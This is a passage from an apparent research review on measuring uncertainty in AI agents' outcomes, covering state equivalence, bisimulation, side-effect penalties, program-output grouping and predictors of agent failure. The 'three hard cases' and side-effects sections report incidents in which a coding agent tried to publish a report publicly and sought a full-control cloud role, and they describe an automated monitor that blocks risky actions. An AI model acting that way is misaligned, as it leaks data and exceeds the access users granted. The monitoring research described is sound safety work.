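The test follows each action for only five steps, so it could miss later effects, and the states it reaches by random play may not be typical of a trained agent. Keshari also had the trained agents pick the most probable class of actions, using the classes for the whole game, instead of the most probable single action. This never improved scores significantly, and the drop in Starpilot's average from 17.9 to 14.7 was not statistically significant either. One possible explanation is that some of the merged actions differ in states that only a trained agent reaches. Similarly,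 a shop that tested its tools only on simple orders could miss differences that appear with gift cards or partial refunds.

Tool-using agents are also harder to test exhaustively. A game has 15 actions, whereas a tool call can contain any text, and few live systems let a tester copy their state.

### The part of the state that matters

Complete final states contain details that nobody cares about, such as the internal number of a refund record. *SMDP Homomorphisms*, by Ravindran and Barto, gives conditions under which such details can safely be left out. A homomorphism maps a detailed system to a simpler one while preserving how the system behaves. Each simple state stands for a group of detailed states. The probability of moving to a simple state must equal the total probability of moving to the detailed states in its group, and the expected reward must be the same in both systems.

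Their example is a square grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal in one corner. Squares A and B are mirror images. Moving east from A has the same effect as moving north from B, because both bring the agent one step closer to the goal. A simpler grid can therefore replace A and B with one square, and the two moves with one action.

Tool-using agents need the same kind of translation. Suppose two runs each create a return label, and the shop's software assigns it the number R-118 in one run and R-934 in the other. Every later call that mentions the label will differ between the runs, even though the agent is doing the same thing. Replacing both numbers with "the return label" makes the calls match.

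Ravindran and Barto also describe how to choose which features of the state to keep. Their method starts with the features the reward depends on, then adds every feature those depend on, until there is nothing left to add. If the reward depends on whether the customer receives the right refund, the order, amount and card must stay. If the shop refuses refunds after 30 days, the description must also record whether the request came before the deadline, but it can leave out the exact time.

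Ravindran and Barto note that these conditions are often too strict to allow any useful simplification of a whole problem, though they may allow one for part of it. In another of their examples, an agent collects objects from five similar rooms. No simplification works for the whole building, but one model of a room can be used for all five. Similarly, a shop may find it easier to write separate descriptions for refunds and address changes than one for everything its agent does.

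### The same possible futures

Two states can agree on everything that matters now and still lead to different results later. Bisimulation is a form of equivalence that excludes such pairs. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) restate Givan, Dean and Greig's definition for decision problems with rewards, under which two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each class of bisimilar states.

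The definition refers to itself, but an algorithm can still find the classes. It starts with all states in one class and splits any class whose members have different rewards or different chances of reaching some other class, until no more splits are needed. The algorithm in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) can start from any grouping and makes only the necessary splits.

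This suggests starting with a few broad outcome classes and splitting a class only when its runs could lead to different later events. A shop could start with "right refund", "wrong refund" and "no refund". If some runs issued the right refund but also closed the customer's account, they would need a separate class, because that customer's next order would fail.

Bisimulation is looser than comparing complete states but stricter than comparing only the relevant fields. Identical complete states have the same futures, as long as the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

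Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied comparing trajectories instead. Comparing the exact states along each trajectory is too strict, because two identical copies of a system count as different if their states are numbered differently. Replacing each state with its equivalence class avoids this problem.

But comparing only the rewards along the way is too loose a test. In one of their examples, two starting states produce the same reward sequences with the same probabilities but are not bisimilar, because chance settles the result on the first step from one state and on the second step from the other.

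A payment system might accept or decline a refund immediately but report the decision the next morning, or it might not decide until the morning. The customer faces the same odds in both cases, but in the second, staff could still correct the card details overnight and change the result. The difference therefore matters for deciding when to involve a human.

Bisimulation is also fragile because it requires probabilities to match exactly, and probabilities estimated from data almost never do. Ferns and colleagues give an example in which two states each have some chance of leading to a third state that earns a small reward. If those chances differ at all, the two states aren't bisimilar.

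Their solution is to measure the distance between states, based on differences in rewards and in the probabilities of what happens next. If one state leads to a successful refund with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.69, the distance between their prospects is 1% of the distance between success and failure. To calculate entropy, however, one still has to use these distances to group states into classes, and grouping states that are within a fixed tolerance of each other has the same problem as the 50p rule for refunds.

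### Three hard cases

The table compares four rules on three pairs of runs.

| Pair of runs | Same calls? | Same complete state? | Same relevant fields? | Same futures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a file, or delete it | No | No | Yes, if the description lists only the folder's contents | No |
| Issue a refund, or issue it and email customer data to an outsider | No | Yes, if the state is only the shop's database | Yes | Yes, if the model covers only the database |
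| Push code to a private repository, or push it to a public one | Yes | No, if the state includes who can read the repository | Yes, if the description lists only the code | No |

In the first pair, a user asks an agent to clear a folder. Archiving and deleting both leave the folder empty, so a test that checks only its contents will treat them as the same, but the user can restore archived files. If the system keeps backups, the user may be able to recover deleted files too, but with more effort.

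Comparing futures doesn't help with the second pair if the model covers only the shop's database. The email doesn't change the database, and the model doesn't represent the person who received the data. A tester therefore has to record what leaves the system, including emails, uploads and data sent in web requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case at the company. Its coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check for risky actions blocked the attempt. A description that recorded only whether the agent had shared the report would not have distinguished the internal drive from the public site.

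The third pair, also from Anthropic, is two uses of the command "git push", which uploads code to a repository, a shared store for a project. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one can leak it. The two commands can be identical because the destination, and who can read it, may be set elsewhere. The automated check now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs.

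Anthropic gives another example of a command whose effect depends on the state. The command "git reset --hard" can discard work that a programmer hasn't yet committed to the project's history, if there is any. The check therefore inspects the state of the repository before allowing the command.

As the push example shows, identical calls can have different consequences even when the tools behave predictably. This causes little trouble when a tester compares ten runs from the same starting state, because the repository's visibility is the same in each unless the agent changes it. It becomes dangerous when someone applies a judgement about one situation to another, for example by letting a single approval of "git push" cover every repository.

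There is some evidence that such context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, including who could read the repository and whether it contained uncommitted changes. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The test doesn't show how much each kind of information contributed to the gain.

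### Measuring side effects and lost options

Equivalence is a yes-or-no question, but some differences matter much more than others. AI safety researchers have proposed ways to measure how much an agent has changed its environment beyond what its task required. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure how much harder it is to reach other states from the situation the agent has created than from the one that would exist if it had done nothing.

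Let R(x, y) be how easily one can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if they are the same state, falls with each step needed, and is 0 if y is out of reach. If s is the current state and b is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is

average over all states y of max(0, R(b, y) − R(s, y))

For example, a file can be in its folder, in the archive or deleted. A user can archive, restore or delete it in one step but can't recover it after deleting it. Each step multiplies reachability by 0.9. Archiving the file lowers the reachability of "in its folder" from 1 to 0.9 and makes nothing else harder to reach, so the penalty, averaged over the three states, is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deleting it lowers the reachability of "in its folder" from 1 to 0 and of "in the archive" from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. A backup that took several steps to restore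 would reduce the penalty for deletion.

The comparison with doing nothing is important because an agent penalised instead for any departure from the starting state would have a reason to prevent changes made by other people. For example, it might try to stop a customer from cancelling an order.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) measures changes in what the agent could achieve. For each of a set of additional goals, it compares how well the agent could pursue that goal after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. A penalty adds up the sizes of these changes, whether gains or losses. In small simulated worlds, even randomly chosen goals were enough to make agents more careful.

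The two measures differ when an agent gains new powers. In another incident that Anthropic describes, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Both roles would have allowed access to the billing information. The broader role makes almost no state harder to reach, so relative reachability gives it a very small penalty. But it makes many other goals easier to achieve, so attainable utility preservation can give it a large penalty.

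Neither measure defines outcome classes by itself, because different outcomes can get the same penalty. For example, mistaken refunds to two different customers may be equally hard to reverse. Both measures can also penalise the change the user asked for, so a designer has to weigh the penalty against the value of completing the task.

They are more useful for deciding which differences a description must keep. No one can list every possible state of a shop's database, but the shop can check a short list of options, such as whether staff can still reverse the payment, whether the customer can still return the other item, and whether the agent has gained access to anything new.

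### How much detail to record

How we describe an outcome can change the measured entropy from zero to the maximum. In Case A, including the exact time of each refund puts every run in its own class and raises the outcome entropy from zero to 3.32 bits. In Case B, recording only that the agent issued one refund lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to zero.

Adding a field to a description can never reduce the entropy, but any increase may not matter. In Case B, adding the exact time as well as the order number raises the entropy by another 2.35 bits. Someone deciding whether to approve the refund needs to know about the variation in order numbers but not in times.

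Describing consequences in too much detail causes needless escalations and makes estimates from ten runs less reliable. Too little detail can hide harm, and this mistake is harder to notice because low entropy looks like a sign of safety.

Comparing runs in the same class can reveal fields missing from the description. If the runs differ only in record numbers and the order of lookups, the class is probably sound. If one run sent an extra email or changed who can access an account, the description needs another field. A language model could help judge whether each difference matters, although it may make mistakes. Program code can be tested more directly by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

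## What has been learned from code, where outcomes can be checked by running it?

Code is the clearest test case for measuring uncertainty over outcomes because it has a precise rule for which outcomes count as the same. Two programs are equivalent if they return the same output for every input, however differently they are written. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, but a tester can run both on a sample of inputs and compare the results. Running a short program also takes little compute and is usually harmless, so researchers can try ten candidates in seconds.

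### Grouping programs by their outputs

The method follows the same pattern as counting the outcomes of an agent's runs:

1. Ask a language model several times to write a program for the same task.
2. Choose a set of test inputs.
3. Run every program on every input and record the outputs, including any crashes.
4. Put programs with identical lists of outputs in the same group.
5. Calculate the entropy from each group's share of the programs.

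The tester only needs to know whether the programs agree, not what the correct outputs are. Suppose a shop asks for a program that accepts returns "within 30 days", and a model writes three versions.

| Program | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept if the number of days is at most 30 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| B: refuse if the number of days is over 30, otherwise accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
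| C: accept if the number of days is under 30 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Programs A and B form one group and C forms another, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Comparing the programs' text would give three groups and 1.58 bits. But if the tester had tried only days 10 and 45, all three programs would have matched and the entropy would have been zero.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of such groups to choose between programs. The system wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem but could submit only ten. About 99% failed the examples in the problem statement, but thousands could remain, many of them equivalent. The researchers trained a second model to write test inputs, grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on those inputs, and submitted one from each group, starting with the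 largest.

This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many ways. With 100,000 programs per problem, grouping raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%. The gain was small, but the same reasoning suggests that disagreement between programs is a sign of error.

### Turning the groups into an uncertainty score

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted semantic entropy to code. They compared programs by symbolic execution, which replaces a specific input with a variable and works out when the program takes each path. This method could reveal that A and C differ on day 30 without anyone choosing that day as a test. Because it is slow, they stopped after ten seconds per pair and treated any pair not yet told apart as equivalent, which can make the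 uncertainty look too low.

They sampled five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. On the easy problems, the correlation between GPT-3.5's uncertainty and the share of tests its top program passed was −0.56. When they ignored the model's probabilities and weighted every program equally, it was −0.51. The original semantic entropy, which compares programs as if they were ordinary text, had a correlation of only −0.04. The model's probability for its top program was only slightly better, at 0.17.

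Unlike ordinary entropy, their score doesn't weight each group's contribution by its probability. In one example, a model wrote three incorrect programs that all behaved differently, but gave one of them a probability of 99.95%. Their score was high, at 7.4, while ordinary entropy would have been below 0.01 bits. The number of different behaviours was more informative here than the model's probabilities.

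Sharma and David also tested a rule that withholds a program when uncertainty is too high. The rule made the right decision in 81.2% of cases, compared with 36.5% for a rule based on the model's probabilities. It withheld a good program in 17.5% of cases. The paper reports that it let a bad program through in 0.01% of cases in a table and 0.02% in the text, but the right decisions and withheld good programs add up to only 98.7% of cases, so the true figure is probably nearer 1%.

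Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, proved a link between disagreement and error. Let E be the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong output for a random input, and let I be the chance that two sampled programs give different outputs. If two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, so

I ≤ 2E

and the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. In Case B, where six runs in ten refund the kettle and four refund the coat, two independent runs would differ 48% of the time. At least 24% of runs must therefore be wrong, whichever item the customer meant. The actual figure is 40% or 60%, so the bound is correct but loose.

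One study tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, with ten programs and 1,000 inputs per task. When a model made errors on a task, its programs disagreed 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Agreement among all the programs was a good but imperfect sign of correctness, since the average error rate on MBPP was still 19% in those cases, compared with 30% across all tasks.

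Sampling more programs improved error detection more than adding test inputs did. With two programs per task, disagreement between them revealed 40% of the MBPP tasks on which GPT-4o made errors. That share rose to 72% with ten programs and 81% with fifty. Increasing the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives, but this is true only if each input has a single correct output. If a task allows several good answers, two correct programs can return different outputs for the same input.

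Another approach, from *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026), measures how much the programs differ. It compares the program shown to the user with each of the other groups, multiplies each group's share by the fraction of inputs on which its output differs, and adds the results. Some differences that involve crashes count as less than a full disagreement. If the shop sees program A, program C contributes 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11. A program that refused every return would contribute 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, in its place, because it would differ from A on two of the three days.

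On LiveCodeBench, with ten programs and ten inputs per problem, this score had an AUROC of 0.81–0.84 across four models, compared with 0.53–0.69 for Valentin and colleagues' measure and 0.61–0.69 for semantic entropy. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are identical on several measures, although their success rates were 31% and 49%, so one set may be a copying error. But the score also beat the other two measures on the remaining two models. For GPT-4o-mini, even three programs and three inputs gave an AUROC of 0.78.

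### Grouping programs without running them

Running code requires suitable inputs and a safe environment with all the software the program needs. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to judge whether two programs would always give the same output. It tested five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models.

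| Measure | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups formed by a model trained to compare sentences | 0.50–0.53, except one model at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Entropy over groups formed by a language model judging behaviour | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Model's confidence at its least certain point in the text | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |

The sentence-comparison model put nearly all the programs in one group, so the resulting score was not much better than guessing. Ye and colleagues had a similar problem using such a model on tool calls. Judging the programs by their behaviour worked much better, though on Java it was little better than the confidence measure, which needs only one program. Counting the groups worked about as well as calculating their entropy.

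The SQL results are the most relevant to agents that look up records. On the 270 SQL problems, a query counted as correct if its output matched that of a reference query. GPT-4o-mini answered only 21% correctly, but functional entropy ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.84. By an upper estimate, the judge misclassified 42–45% of SQL answers by treating equivalent queries as different, which inflates the measured uncertainty.

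Running the queries avoids relying on a judge. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) describes a system that runs several candidate queries, groups those with identical results, and uses each group's share of the candidates as a measure of confidence. When confidence is low, a language model reviews the candidates more fully. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure but notes that running many queries on a large company database can be too expensive. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes agreement between results as a strong signal, but one that requires extra time, computation and a safe place to run the queries.

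Two queries can return the same result on one database and different results on another. "Orders over £50" and "orders of £50 or more" match if no order costs exactly £50. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants today's list, but it does to someone who plans to run the query every month. In that case, a tester should try the query on several versions of the database.

### Asking the user when programs disagree

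Disagreement can also reveal an unclear request. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list but doesn't specify the order, a model may write some programs that sort in ascending order and others that sort in descending order. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses these differences to decide when to ask the user a question.

A language model writes some test inputs, and the system makes small changes to them to produce many more. The model then writes several programs, and the system runs them on these inputs. If all the outputs match, the system returns one of the programs. If they don't, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model uses the differences to write questions for the user, adds the answers to the request, and writes a final program.

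Mu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 and ten participants on 427 MBPP tasks. The programs' outputs differed on 140 tasks, and the system asked an average of 2.85 questions about each of those 140. The participants' answers raised the share of tasks solved from 71.0% to 80.8%. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, reached 73.8%.

The gain may be smaller in practice because participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, which real users usually don't have. The comparison with GPT-Engineer also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing when to ask, since ClarifyGPT may have asked better questions. A bug in one of the generated programs is enough to trigger a question, even if the request was clear.

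Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that unclear requests often lead to programs that behave the same. This is a more serious problem for ClarifyGPT, which assumes the programs will differ. They tested three models on tasks with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. On 50–73% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically. On 23–55%, the programs agreed and were all wrong, compared with 10–16% on the original tasks.

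One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the tests required the largest integer. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 implemented the same wrong interpretation even though the request included an example of the right one.

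Richter and Papadakis then simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, using GPT-4.1-mini to write the programs and a language model that knew the correct behaviour to play the user. Asking questions raised the success rate from 36% to 51% on ambiguous MBPP tasks, but only from 11% to 14% on contradictory ones. The system returned a wrong program without asking anything in 11–50% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

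Asking a question can also hide an error. The share of ambiguous tasks on which the programs all agreed but were wrong rose from 23% to 37% after one question. The questions address only differences between the programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ in how they handle an empty list, the user's answer can make them agree without correcting the main mistake.

Using several models could reveal more interpretations. On ambiguous tasks, two programs from the same model gave different outputs on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for programs from different models. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites these results, which come from the test set introduced in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) applies the same grouping to programs from several models.

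Mitsui's own method creates the disagreement on purpose. A model lists the questions a request leaves open, then writes two programs that differ only in their answer to one of them. The method keeps a test input only if the two programs give different outputs, and the user chooses between those outputs. For the returns program, the shop would see that one version accepts a return on day 30 and the other refuses it.

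Mitsui tested this on 40 tasks, each with one question deliberately left open, and found an input that distinguished the two interpretations in 92.5% of them. The resulting choice captured the intended question for 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with another. It is difficult to decide which questions are worth the user's time. When Mitsui asked a model to review requests for possible ambiguities, it typically listed seven, and only 17% of those listed concerned the question deliberately left open. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) notes that earlier studies showed little about which kinds of ambiguity are easy or hard for models to recognise.

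### Missed differences and side effects

Poorly chosen test inputs can make different programs look equivalent. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for the 40 tasks, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that separated the two interpretations. This is the same mistake as testing the returns program only on days 10 and 45. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' own inputs with generated ones, the share of tasks with unanimous but wrong programs rose by 3–14% in relative terms on most of the altered task sets, but fell by about half on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks.

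Comparing outputs is also harder when programs do more than return a value. He et al. tested their score on BigCodeBench, whose tasks include side effects, random operations and questions with several valid answers. Matching exact outputs would have put correct programs into different groups, so they grouped programs by which of the task's requirements they met. The score's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.84 for the same model on LiveCodeBench. Mu et al. say that ClarifyGPT is unsuitable for tasks with complex inputs, such as images, and may not work well for programs that return no output.

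Most actions by a tool-using agent have this problem. A refund call, for example, may return only a confirmation. To compare such actions by their results, a tester has to run each one in a separate copy of the system and block real payments and messages.

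## Do repeated runs of a tool-using agent predict when it will fail?

In most settings that researchers have tested, an agent is more likely to fail on tasks where its repeated runs disagree. It is less clear whether a tester should compare the outcomes of the runs or only the actions. Bouchard and Chauhan provide the most direct evidence on this question because they scored the same runs both ways.

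### Comparing one run with three others

Bouchard and Chauhan tested five language models on four sets of tasks. In three sets, taken from τ-bench's successor τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated customers of a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) or a phone company (114). The fourth has 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-calling benchmark. For each task, the agent completed one reference run at temperature 0 and three more at 0.7. The researchers then measured how well the reference run's agreement with the other three predicted whether it passed the benchmark's own checks for success.

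The outcome measure, the trajectory equivalence rate, is the share of the three extra runs that reach the same task-relevant outcome as the reference run. A second language model judges this by reading the transcripts of two runs and comparing their net effects, so it should ignore extra lookups, a different order of calls, or a mistake that the agent later reversed. If the customer asked for several things, all of them must end the same way. If neither run dealt with the request, the two match only if they stopped in the same way, such as by refusing for the same reason. The judge doesn't see the correct answer, and two runs that make the same mistake count as equivalent.

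Action-set consistency compares the kinds of action that two runs used, ignoring arguments, order and repetition. It divides the number of kinds that appear in both runs by the number that appear in either. Suppose one run finds the customer by email, lists the orders and issues a refund, while another finds the customer by postcode, checks the refund policy, lists the orders and issues the refund. If each of these steps has its own tool, the runs share two kinds of action out of five, which gives 0.4. The final score is the average over the three comparisons.

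In Case A, every route ends in the same refund, so the trajectory equivalence rate should be 1, while action-set consistency is lower. In Case B, the agent refunds either the kettle or the coat but uses the same three tools in every run, so action-set consistency is 1. The trajectory equivalence rate, however, falls whenever another run picks a different item.

The outcome measure depends on the judge's accuracy. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final state of the database on 1,365 pairs of runs from the shop and airline tasks. They treated two runs as equivalent if both reached the correct state, and as different if only one did. The judge was right about 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent (its precision) and identified 93% of the pairs that were equivalent (its recall). A larger judge model gave the same verdict on 91% of the airline pairs.

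The check left out pairs in which both runs failed, because two runs that miss the correct state may have gone wrong in the same way or in different ways. Such pairs make up 46% of the comparisons in the τ²-bench tasks, and the judge's accuracy on them is unknown.

### Where comparing outcomes worked and where it failed

The table shows AUROC for the two measures with all five models on the airline tasks and with one model on the other τ²-bench tasks.

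| Model and tasks | Success rate | Trajectory equivalence rate | Action-set consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 74% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MiniMax-M3, airline | 74% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b, airline | 52% | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| gpt-4o-mini, airline | 24% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 20% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| gpt-4o-mini, shop | 37% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| gpt-4o-mini, phone company | 11% | 0.34 | 0.38 |

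The trajectory equivalence rate scored highest, 0.868, with Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks. Comparing only the agent's closing messages scored 0.832 there, while no measure of action similarity scored above 0.63. For this model, what the agent said it had done predicted failure much better than which tools it had used. But only 13 of the 50 reference runs failed, so the 0.868 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.98.

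The lowest AUROC was 0.342, for gpt-4o-mini on the phone company's tasks. An AUROC below 0.5 means runs with more agreement were more likely to have failed. Bouchard and Chauhan attribute this to the 11% success rate, which meant the judge mostly compared failed runs with other failed runs. Their averages across all τ²-bench tasks show how such comparisons can reverse the score.

| Pair of runs | Judged to have the same outcome | Similarity of action order |
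|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 95% | 0.74 |
| One succeeded and one failed | 22% | 0.58 |
| Both failed | 40% | 0.52 |

If most runs fail, a successful reference run will usually be compared with three failed ones, and the judge will match it to each about 22% of the time. A failed reference run will match other failures about 40% of the time, so it will look more certain. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, these averages would make failed runs score as more certain than successful ones whenever fewer than about one run in five succeeded.

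This rule is very rough because real tasks differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded on 11% of the phone company's tasks, but the outcome measure did slightly better than chance at picking out its failures. When successes cluster on the easier tasks, a successful run will usually have other successful runs of the same task to match.

Comparing the order of actions gives a weaker signal where success is common, but one that is less likely to reverse where success is rare. Even when most runs fail, a successful run looks slightly more consistent than a failed one (0.58 against 0.52), because failed runs resemble each other least. On the phone company's tasks, this comparison scored 0.52 for gpt-4o-mini, which is little better than guessing but not misleading.

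### Neither measure is clearly better overall

Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task set, the trajectory equivalence rate had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.705 for measures of action consistency. The comparison unfairly favors action consistency. Bouchard and Chauhan tried four such measures (the first action, the set of action types, how often each type appeared, and their order), and the average uses whichever scored highest for each combination. The outcome family had only one measure, so its average includes that measure's score even where it did badly.

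A tester has to choose one measure before knowing which runs will fail. Averaging the 20 published scores for action-set consistency alone gives about 0.66, slightly below the outcome measure. The gap is larger on the airline tasks, where action-set consistency averages 0.54 and the outcome measure 0.69. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the individual scores, whose 95% intervals typically extend 0.10 or more on either side, so the experiment doesn't show that either approach is better in general.

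The extra runs may not be worthwhile. Asking the agent's own model to assess the transcript of a single run scored 0.691 on average, taking the better of two ways of asking. An even simpler method, counting the agent's turns and treating long runs as risky, averages about 0.66 on the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 0.68 for the trajectory equivalence rate. On the airline tasks, counting tool calls did better than comparing outcomes, at 0.73 against 0.69. Bouchard and Chauhan compared these scores but didn't combine them, so it is unclear how much repeated runs would add to a prediction based on the length of one run.

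### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Action-set consistency does not depend on when the agent took each action. The agent may take the same action in two runs for different reasons, or reach the same situation after different numbers of steps. GraphACM, the method from Ma and colleagues, therefore compares only actions taken from matching states.

The method runs the agent ten times and merges matching states into a graph. At each state that two or more runs visited, it calculates the share of pairs of runs that took the same action. In the saltshaker task, for example, the ten runs split evenly between two first actions, so 20 of the 45 pairs agree and the starting state scores 0.44. The second countertop, where all the runs act alike, scores 1. To get the overall score, the method gives more weight to states that more runs visited, counts states that only one run reached as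 zero, and divides by the total number of actions.

GraphACM averaged an AUROC of 0.811 with arguments and 0.794 without. On the same tasks, action-set consistency averaged 0.680 and entropy over complete action sequences averaged 0.632. The entropy measure was little better than chance on AppWorld, a benchmark with long sequences of calls to simulated apps, probably because nearly every run there is unique and so most tasks get the same score.

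These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.686 for judged outcomes. Ma and colleagues used ten runs, not four, and different tasks. They also predicted whether at least half of the runs would succeed, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan predicted whether one particular run would succeed. GraphACM's tests didn't include a measure that compared outcomes.

GraphACM also takes consequences into account. It compares what two runs do next only if they are in the same state, which in AppWorld requires that they have made the same successful changes and read the same information. In the refund example, it would not compare the closing message of a run that refunded the kettle with that of a run that refunded the coat.

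Run length probably contributes to the score too. In the household tasks, failed tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average and successful ones took 15 to 23. Long, wandering runs pass through many states that no other run visits, and each one lowers the score. Ma and colleagues found that without the correction for length, their score ranked failed tasks above successful ones, but they didn't test how well length alone would predict failure. They did test the agent's stated confidence after each run, which scored 0.769 on average and beat GraphACM for one of the three models on the shopping tasks.

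### Different routes to different answers

Question difficulty partly explains the link Mehta found, over 8,000 runs, between varied routes and wrong answers, so he looked separately at questions that the models usually answered correctly. On these, three models were still more accurate when they acted consistently, by 16.5, 11.2 and 6.8 percentage points. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no difference, perhaps because it got more than 90% of these questions right whether or not it was consistent.

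In question answering, the final answer is the closest thing to an outcome. Mehta reports the best predictor of errors for each of four models. For three of them, it was the entropy of the final answers, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.71. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was the number of distinct action sequences, with an AUROC of 0.78.

Gemini is the clearest case in which variety in a model's routes predicted errors better than disagreement among its answers. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised the other models' accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, although they then answered only 54–62% of the questions. The same rule raised Gemini's accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, because its runs often agreed on a wrong answer. But Gemini was right on 86.5% of the questions where it took at most two routes and on 41.2% of those where it took four or more.

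### Why variation in actions might carry its own information

One reason is that the same uncertainty can affect both an agent's actions and their result. Yagubyan found that ambiguous instructions reduced the consistency of arguments by 28% compared with structured ones, a larger effect than changing the model. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. An agent that doesn't know what the customer wants may start each run with a different search, so the runs visibly differ even if they all end in the same wrong refund.

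Failing agents also tend to repeat searches, try other tools and take longer, which gives the runs more chances to differ. This would explain why the order of actions was least similar when both runs had failed, and why simply counting turns predicts failure fairly well. Outcome measures are designed to ignore such differences if the runs end in the same place.

With three extra runs, the trajectory equivalence rate can usually take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many tasks will tie even if some are much riskier than others. A measure of action similarity can rank tasks within those ties because it has many more possible values. It also avoids the judge's errors.

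None of this proves that action variation improves a prediction that already uses outcomes. To show that, a study would have to test whether a predictor given both measures does better than one given outcomes alone. Mehta tested a different combination, behavioural consistency with the agent's stated confidence, and found no improvement over consistency alone.

### Learning which actions lead to failure

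Measures of consistency treat all differences between runs alike unless someone specifies which ones matter. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) instead used labelled runs to learn which features are associated with success. They collected 50 runs per task from three models on customer service, tool calling and simulated medical consultations. A text encoder converted each action, and each response from a tool or user, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Simple classifiers then learned from about 33 runs of a task and predicted whether the rest succeeded.

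The best of these classifiers had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. Gill and colleagues kept only tasks on which the same agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The classifiers compared runs of the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the result.

The actions alone contained most of the useful information. On the customer-service tasks, classifiers that saw only the agent's actions did as well as those that also saw the responses, both with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93. The responses helped more on the medical tasks. It is not surprising that actions are enough in a case like the refund, where the call itself shows whether the agent chose the kettle or the coat. The responses would matter much more in an environment like Case C, where the payment system sometimes accepts a call and sometimes declines the same one.

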